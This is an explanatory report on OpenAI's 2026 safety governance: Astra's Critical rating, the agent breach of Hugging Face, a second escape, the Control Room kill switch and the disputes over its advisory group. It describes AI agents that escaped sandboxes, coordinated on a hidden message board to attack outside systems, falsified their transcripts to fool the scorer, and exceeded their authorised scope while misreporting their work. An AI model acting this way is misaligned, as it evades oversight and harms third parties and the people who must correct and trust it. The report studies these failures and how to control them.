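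OpenAI writes that the internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for Astra's public launch. The group probably recommended release and leadership agreed. But OpenAI does not say whether the group attached conditions, whether any members disagreed, or how it viewed the decline in monitorability.

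In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI attributes its judgements about Astra to "we" and does not mention the SAG, whereas it stated the group's finding directly for ChatGPT agent in 2025. The SAG presumably made or endorsed Astra's Critical rating, since the framework gives it that job.

OpenAI published a great deal about the evidence, including results that made its safeguards look weaker. Outside experts can use this to argue about whether the launch was wise, but they cannot find out whether the SAG raised the same objections or whether anyone answered them.

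### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has three provisions specific to a model at the Critical level.

| Provision | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimize risk during development as well as after release | Required stronger isolation and monitoring for Astra from 7 August |
| Halt further development until adequate safeguards have been specified | Paused work that did not meet its new requirements, but continued the rest |
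| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced an update on 18 August, but did not publish one before the rating or the launch |

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied with the second provision. The duty to halt applies once a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August the company knew only that Astra might have reached that level. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had specified safeguards and tested many of them.

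The case is weaker if Astra was already at Critical when the warning came, as the later tests suggest. On 18 August OpenAI said it had spent the previous weeks defining stronger security requirements and had started putting them in place. Some Astra training and testing went ahead in that period. That work had to meet the new requirements, so OpenAI was much more careful than usual, but it did not halt development in the ordinary sense.

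OpenAI could remove the incentive to delay confirming a Critical rating by requiring the halt as soon as it cannot rule that rating out. Anthropic followed the same principle with Claude Opus 4.

The third provision was an expectation rather than a promise, so OpenAI did not strictly break a commitment by missing it, but the omission was still significant. On 18 August the company said that it needed an approach broader than its current framework, and two weeks later it cleared its most dangerous model for release under that same framework.

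#### Was there a Critical standard?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a general standard for safeguards at the Critical level by the end of November 2026. The closest thing is a short passage in its 1 September post, which requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets. The safeguards must also rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions that could cause significant harm.

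These are sensible goals, but OpenAI doesn't say how to tell whether a model has met them. It could have required, for example, that the monitor stop a dangerous action within a stated number of seconds. It also published the goals on the same day it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so nobody outside the company could check the safeguards against a standard set in advance.

The passage covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI is preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to work out what such a model could contribute and which safeguards might help. If OpenAI publishes the resulting standard before it has a model to release, outsiders can judge the decision much more easily.

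In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that "sufficiently minimizing" risk sounds like the right requirement for any level of danger, so the phrase gives little information about any particular level. OpenAI then used the same phrase for Astra as for ChatGPT agent, which it had rated only High.

The same wording can require stronger safeguards for a more dangerous model. If a successful attack with Astra would do ten times as much damage as one with an earlier model, safeguards would have to make success one-tenth as likely to keep the expected harm the same. This calculation requires an estimate of the harm, and OpenAI has not published one for either model.

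### Two other decisions about powerful models

OpenAI let a wide range of customers use Astra but limited what most of them could get it to do. Anthropic took a more restrictive approach in April 2026, when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

Restricting access to a model matters most if a safeguard fails. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak for a widely available model can use it from an ordinary account. If access is restricted, an attacker first has to get in, and the developer has far fewer users to watch. But most defenders and researchers can't use the model either. Restricting customers also does little about a misaligned model, which could cause harm while working for an honest company.

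Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and did not adequately report its work. An agent with these faults might change a server's security settings when asked to repair one file, then report only the repair.

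The decision therefore depended on alignment tests rather than a new capability rating. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating because it judged the safeguards and the model's behaviour good enough. GPT-6.1 was presumably about as capable or more so, but its behaviour was not good enough. Astra had done well in the same areas a few weeks earlier, misreporting its coding work at about a quarter of Sol's rate. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse than Astra or OpenAI had since raised its standards.

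There is no public evidence that the SAG took part in the decision to hold GPT-6.1 back. On 18 November OpenAI cited the model as an example of waiting when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. In the same post it said that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which leaves open whether this one was. Under the framework, the SAG recommends whether to deploy a model, but staff or leadership could presumably hold one back without asking the group.

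## What happens when evidence suggests that safeguards are failing?

OpenAI's written rule requires the company to investigate, but not to stop anything in the meantime. In practice, it has paused substantial work. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August. After a smaller escape in September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

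### What the rule requires

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI has reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for either step and no level of evidence or danger at which OpenAI must act. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to suspending the model during the review.

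Suppose a researcher sends OpenAI a prompting method that gets weapons advice out of a released model. Staff would have to check that the method works and ask whether the remaining safeguards are good enough. They could take two hours or two months without breaking the rule, and in the meantime anyone else who knew the method could keep using it.

Some flexibility is sensible, because many reports will turn out to be mistaken or trivial, and because the right response from OpenAI depends on what has failed.

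| Response | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | Staff time | A similar fault may remain |
| Add monitoring | Computing power and false alarms | Someone still has to act on the alerts |
| Narrow access | Legitimate users lose features or accounts | An attacker may be among the remaining users |
| Withdraw the model | Customers' products stop working | The company can't take back help the model has already given |
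| Stop training or testing | Delayed research and idle computers | Models already in use carry on as before |

Stopping a test early can be worthwhile even if the alarm is probably false. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping costs $1 million and letting a real attack continue costs $50 million. Stopping is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2%. A company that waits for confirmation of an attack requires far more certainty than that.

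### Why OpenAI thought its models were contained

The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but the agents could still use a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

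OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated this sandbox. OpenAI had also removed many of the safeguards that protect its products, as it usually does for capability tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Containment therefore depended heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI's products have instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests and a second model that can review risky actions. None of these protected the test. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

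OpenAI later found, in a preliminary result, that its ordinary product set-up could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI could not have used every safeguard in that set-up, because a filter that blocks hacking would ruin a hacking test. But monitoring can leave the model's abilities unchanged and still alert staff when an agent attacks the wrong target, so the lack of monitoring is the hardest omission to defend.

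The test itself also contributed to the problem, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of them were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

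| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or understand its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
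| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared service | They took the service offline and blocked the faults they had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

The June decision is probably the most revealing. Responders had worked out that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move around the network. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so activity that would otherwise have looked alarming may have seemed normal. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

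In July, staff treated the problem as a security fault. They removed exposed credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about one of them. These repairs were useful but did not address why agents kept trying to get out. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. The agents had a new board and internet access by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed.

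OpenAI also failed to pass on what its own people knew. Responders had found the message board in June, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about it. They might have been much less willing to restart the tests if they had known that agents had been sharing methods for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

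### Who noticed the attack?

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, which was carried out by an autonomous AI agent. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained the attack, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others refused.

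On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. Responders did not connect this activity with Hugging Face until 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

By then the attack had been over for a week. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity on the message board fell sharply late the next day. OpenAI's responders had not yet noticed the attack, so their response did not end it.

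OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made that judgement after the fact, and for its investigation it had improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of incident. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

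#### How reliable is this account?

The evidence about the agents is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI's response. METR and Redwood Research had more than a thousand complete transcripts for their investigation, but the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response process or planned repairs. The public account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR says that, apart from the cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this concern makes them easier to trust.

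The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Agents tried to falsify them because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found the answer. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had managed to disguise at least one action, though only on a small scale. A future monitor that relies on such transcripts could miss the behaviour it is meant to catch.

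The two investigations also emphasize different motives. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a main driver. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. Hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent a repeat by agents that can already produce the answers, but teaching models to stop when a task is impossible might help in either case.

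### What OpenAI stopped, and when it restarted

OpenAI first stopped ExploitGym and cut the research systems' outside connections. It also paused the use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume.

Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work with its family of models and locked away the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after it connected its models to the attack, OpenAI found another copy from the same family still running, with little traffic.

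For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller training runs and tests to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

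Concern about Astra's hacking ability also contributed to these pauses, so the Hugging Face attack was not their only cause. As part of the pauses, OpenAI moved staff to safety and security work and accepted delays to its most important research.

OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. Its technical report says the repairs went through its established safety governance processes, and describes the roles of the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It does not say that the SAG ordered any of the stops. Stopping a run in the first hours may have to happen without the SAG, since a committee that weighs written reports is badly suited to an emergency. But restarting a large training run weeks later is much more like the decisions the SAG normally reviews.

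### The second escape

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, which it used to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

This time OpenAI's own monitor detected the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

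Compared with July, the September breach suggests that OpenAI had become better at detecting failures but still could not reliably contain its models. In July, OpenAI learned of the attack after the victim had announced it. In September, it caught a much smaller breach itself and stopped far more work than the single run involved. The company had spent much of the summer strengthening its barriers and had tried to break through them itself, but a model still got past them because of a mistake in the settings.

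The September response was also more cautious than the written rule required. OpenAI could have fixed the error and carried on, much as it did on 7 July, but it stopped related work as well. A configuration error that survives several weeks of testing suggests that similar errors are likely, so staff have good reason to look for them before they let other models continue.

### New conditions for training

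Eight days after the second escape, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

A safety case is useful when something goes wrong because it records what the developer was relying on. Suppose a team wants to let a model write and run code. The team claims that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor will detect any attempt, and that staff can stop the model quickly. If the model reaches the internet but the monitor detects it, the first claim has failed and the second has held. The team then knows which part of its argument to repair, and it is harder to argue afterwards that isolation never mattered.

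In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that fully implementing OpenAI's proposal would be a huge improvement, though he is unsure it would be enough. His caution is reasonable, because before July OpenAI could have written a fairly persuasive safety case based on a sandbox it had tested and validated. That case would have been wrong because it would have underestimated what many agents could do together.

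By November OpenAI had made the requirement part of its daily operations. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that staff must link an approved safety case to every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The rule's value depends on how demanding the approval is. If one general document can cover hundreds of different jobs, researchers may stop thinking about the risks of each.

#### A review before each stage

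OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees and release to the public. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave during the research stage, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that point. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of this isolation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

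Once employees use a model for practical work, they may give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages and code. The model needs that access to be useful, so isolation offers less protection. OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system and real-time monitoring. OpenAI watches in particular for attempts to get around restrictions or send confidential data to the wrong place.

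The review before internal use is probably the most valuable addition, because it comes long before the usual pre-launch review and because safeguards that worked in research may not work inside the company. But since the SAG's part in these reviews is optional, OpenAI could give a model access to the company's code without consulting the SAG, which will later advise on releasing the model.

#### Wider monitoring and faster decisions

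OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. By November it was monitoring frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

It has also changed what happens after an alarm. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, responders left a test running although they knew that agents were behaving in ways nobody had intended.

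This is a much better rule for emergencies than the one in the Preparedness Framework, because it has a deadline and uncertainty counts in favour of stopping. Its weak point is that an hour is a long time. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which would avoid the wait, but a false alarm might stop valuable work.

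OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a job and who can approve restarting it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems when it disclosed six more incidents on 16 September. These changes address the failure to pass on the warning from May. They will work only if staff feel able to report a problem that could halt a colleague's project.

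The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do those investigations or at least review them. An outside investigator could ask why on-call staff let the test continue in June, which METR's own investigation did not cover.

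### A central off switch

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. It gives each job an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitor or staff member has stopped the job, the model produces nothing more for it.

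The switch is in the software that runs the models rather than in each research program. Researchers write many programs and change them often, so a stop button in each would be easy to leave out or break. The few shared systems that run the models are easier to control. Those systems temporarily store permissions to cope with the number of requests, which causes the 35-second delay. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

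Control Room also "fails closed", meaning that models stop answering if the service breaks. This prevents an attacker from keeping an agent running by disabling the service, but it also means an ordinary technical fault could halt research across the company. When OpenAI announced the system, this protection already covered frontier research and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

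A central switch would have helped in July, when OpenAI needed days to find and stop every job that used the research model. But the 35 seconds are counted from when someone or something decides to intervene, and the long delay in July came before that decision.

Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. After using Control Room, staff would still need to search for stolen credentials, altered files and programs that keep running without the model.

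### How Anthropic responded to its own incidents

Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in mid-August that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It chose what to stop by type of activity, while OpenAI mostly paused particular models and training runs.

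Stopping an activity makes sense if the main fault is in the test environment, since any capable model might exploit it, but stopping a particular model makes more sense if it behaves unusually badly wherever it runs. OpenAI had reason to do both in July, because its research model carried out most of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated parts of it.

In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so its summer pause was presumably voluntary. Most of what OpenAI stopped was presumably voluntary too. Both companies interrupted valuable work after real incidents, but future management could decide differently without breaking a clear promise.

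### Why it matters when the evidence appears

A company can act with the least disruption on evidence it finds before release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, customers could keep using the previous model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than its predecessor at reporting its work honestly and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further, so it did not have to discard all its work.

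The decision to wait was still commercially awkward because rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. But the evidence came from tests designed to inform this choice, and waiting was the obvious response to a bad result. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

Evidence from internal use is harder to act on because the company has to interrupt its own research. It is also easier to keep quiet. In May, agents reached the internet without permission and an internal team noticed, but OpenAI described this publicly only after the July attack had led to an investigation. Hugging Face had its own security team and its own reasons to report a break-in. An agent that damages only its developer's systems may leave no outside victim to do the same. (California has since sued OpenAI over this and other incidents, ITPro reports.)

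After release, many more people can find faults in the safeguards. Government testers, security researchers and ordinary users try things that the developer didn't think of, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Attackers can find the same faults, and may have been using a jailbreak for weeks by the time the company hears about it, so staff need to search old conversations for it as well as block new attempts.

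OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models it serves to customers, so it could probably withdraw one quickly, but deciding whether to do so is harder. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records, and OpenAI discovers that the same model helps hackers break into power stations. Withdrawing the model would stop the misuse but also disrupt the hospital. OpenAI might do better to turn off the model's ability to run code, or limit that ability to customers it has checked, while it repairs the safeguards.

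Before a launch, the staff who want to release a model have to persuade the SAG that the model's safeguards are good enough. After the launch, the model stays available unless someone shows that the safeguards aren't good enough. Uncertain evidence could therefore be enough to delay a launch but not to withdraw a model that has already been released.

OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in research, but its framework sets no time limit for a released model that millions of people can use. OpenAI could reduce this difference by setting a deadline for released products too. For example, it could promise to restrict the affected feature if it confirmed a serious jailbreak and couldn't fix it within two days. The right deadline would depend on the threat, and would be shorter for hacking than for biological weapons.

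## Can an advisory body restrain the company that appoints it?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no power to stop a launch, and it works for the people who decide whether to launch. It can restrain them only if rejecting its advice has consequences for them, such as a fight with the board, a fine or a public scandal. New laws in California and Europe have made those consequences somewhat more serious, but they don't give the SAG any authority over the launch itself.

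### A committee inside the chain of command

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG, pays for the tests it relies on, and can decide without it or reject its recommendation. The members are also senior employees, so they presumably own shares whose value depends partly on OpenAI launching good models before its rivals do.

A company's influence over its advisers can matter even when everyone is honest. Suppose a filter has failed in 4 of 200 jailbreak attempts, and a member of the group has to say whether that calls for a six-week delay. Her colleagues have worked on the model for a year, and her own term on the group ends in the spring. She could sincerely conclude that 4 failures are tolerable, while an equally sincere reviewer with no stake in the launch might conclude that they aren't.

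Leadership can also weaken a review without overruling anyone, by giving it too little time or money. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. When the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A shortage of resources could likewise prevent the SAG from carrying out a deep dive.

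### Does the framework guarantee any safeguards?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the objection more systematically. It uses affordance analysis, a method for working out what an object lets people do. A football, for instance, lets people play a game but doesn't require them to.

One analysis of version 2 sorts its provisions by strength. Nobody can get around a "demand" or a "refusal". A "request" or an "encouragement" steers people toward an action without compelling it, and "allow" is neutral. The analysis found no demands for safety work. The one refusal it identified protects leadership by preventing the SAG from blocking a decision.

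| Provision in version 2 | How Coggins and colleagues classify it | Does the classification hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the SAG | A request that leadership alone determine who carries out evaluations | Partly. The SAG reviews evaluations, but other staff run them |
| Leadership can decide without the SAG | A refusal to let the SAG block leadership | Yes |
| OpenAI drops the labels "low" and "medium" | Encouragement to deploy models with medium capabilities | Doubtful. The 2023 beta already allowed this |
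| The board may reverse a decision | A request for intervention, not a demand | Yes, as a reading of the text, but the board has this power anyway |

They also found that OpenAI asks for evaluations in only 3 of 24 categories of AI risk. OpenAI tests for some of the others, such as bias and false statements, under different policies, but the SAG has no assigned role in judging those results.

The main claim is correct if a "guarantee" means that OpenAI could not launch without a particular safeguard, because leadership can accept any residual risk under version 2. However, Coggins and colleagues partly base the claim on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and a statute is also only a document. People obey statutes because somebody can punish them if they don't, so it matters more who could punish OpenAI for not following its framework. No American law required the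 company to follow it when the paper came out in September 2025, but a California law began requiring this in January 2026.

The paper also wrongly describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as co-leading the board's Safety and Security Committee, relying on an announcement from May 2024. He had left about a year before the paper appeared, so the committee was more independent than Coggins and colleagues thought.

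OpenAI has since adopted a firmer rule. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 states that the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently minimise the risk. Leadership therefore can't call a risk unacceptable and launch without reducing it. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so a determined CEO would only have to reach a different conclusion about the risk and write down the reasons.

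### The board, the written record and the staff

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the SAG is one of several checks. The board can reverse a launch, OpenAI has to document the SAG's reasoning, and employees can raise concerns.

The board is the most powerful of these bodies, since directors can dismiss a chief executive whatever a safety policy says. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because the directors thought he had misled them. Transformer recounts that 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and he returned.

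That dispute wasn't about whether to launch a model, and reversing one launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a CEO. But directors may be reluctant to oppose a CEO whom the staff support, and they can intervene in time only if someone tells them about the problem.

A written record of its advice could help a safety advisory group (SAG) restrain the company. If the SAG recommends a delay and leadership refuses, a director, regulator or court can later ask for the record. A CEO who expects this has some reason to be careful. But staff may expect it too, and start raising their doubts by phone instead of in writing.

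Raising concerns depends on employees believing that it won't cost them their jobs. The events of October 2026 have made that harder to believe.

### Two episodes before version 2

OpenAI ran an earlier review body, the Deployment Safety Board, jointly with Microsoft. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had. It said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

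Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, contains two more allegations involving this safety board. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contested changes to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one. He also reportedly told a senior colleague that OpenAI's legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review. When the colleague checked, the company's top lawyer didn't know where Altman had got that idea.

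If these accounts are accurate, people failed to ask for the safety board's advice or misreported it, rather than rejecting it. A veto would not have helped much unless OpenAI and Microsoft had also made it technically impossible to release a model without a recorded approval.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, drew complaints that staff had too little time to test its safety. In July, The Washington Post reported that they had squeezed the tests into a single week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One unnamed employee said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the Preparedness team said the week had been long enough to finish the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful.

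Both descriptions could be true, because a team can finish every required test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result. The SAG existed by then, but an advisory group can do little about leadership's deadline unless it is willing to say that the evidence isn't ready.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new law. Fortune reported the complaint and OpenAI's answer.

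The dispute is about two passages in version 2. In the table of thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. In a separate passage, it mentions such safeguards for models that have High capability in any area and also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long operations without direction.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone required the safeguards, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this finding. OpenAI also said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

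The Midas Project's reading fits the text better than OpenAI's. The cybersecurity requirement has no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI could easily have added one, since it wrote that condition in the other passage. OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it intended, because companies do write unclear policies and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the complaint by the end of November 2026.

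The SAG's members oversee the framework, so they should be the most likely to object when a launch doesn't fit its wording. Instead, OpenAI cited their judgement to defend the launch. They may have been right about the model's autonomy, but if the framework required the safeguards anyway, that finding didn't settle whether the launch complied. Nobody outside the company could ask the group why it had accepted the narrower reading.

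### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni had worked on alignment tests.

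The two sides disagree about why the three researchers lost their jobs. According to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher METR had hired to help with its investigation. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

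OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

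The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of a press leak about Astra's design and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes.

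The public evidence doesn't settle this. A company can reasonably keep personnel matters private and protect its designs, and Korbak's job didn't entitle him to share everything with METR. But OpenAI's claim about a further breach is impossible to assess without details. The company may also have enforced a real rule more strictly than it would have against less troublesome employees. It would help to know whether other staff who used Signal with outside partners kept their jobs.

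The SAG needs the staff who write its reports to include bad news, so the effect of the job losses on other employees may matter more to it than the motive for them. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He isn't a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible, since few employees would want to test what is allowed after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs.

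Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the SAG, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to keep its promise about embedded assessors. In a later post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Balesni wrote that the assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. OpenAI's research leaders replied to the letter, agreeing that monitoring is important, but they didn't offer the new rules.

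*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there was independent oversight.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and continued tests despite evidence that it could not contain its models. It calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

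The state still has to prove these allegations. Some of them overlap with facts OpenAI has already published, such as the warnings its staff missed in May and June. But missing a warning doesn't necessarily break a policy, and the state doesn't specify in the complaint's introduction which policies the company allegedly broke. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents could range from a serious intrusion to an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have.

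Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. A spokesman said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the state. California Attorney General Rob Bonta disputes that OpenAI dealt constructively with the state, and his office alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

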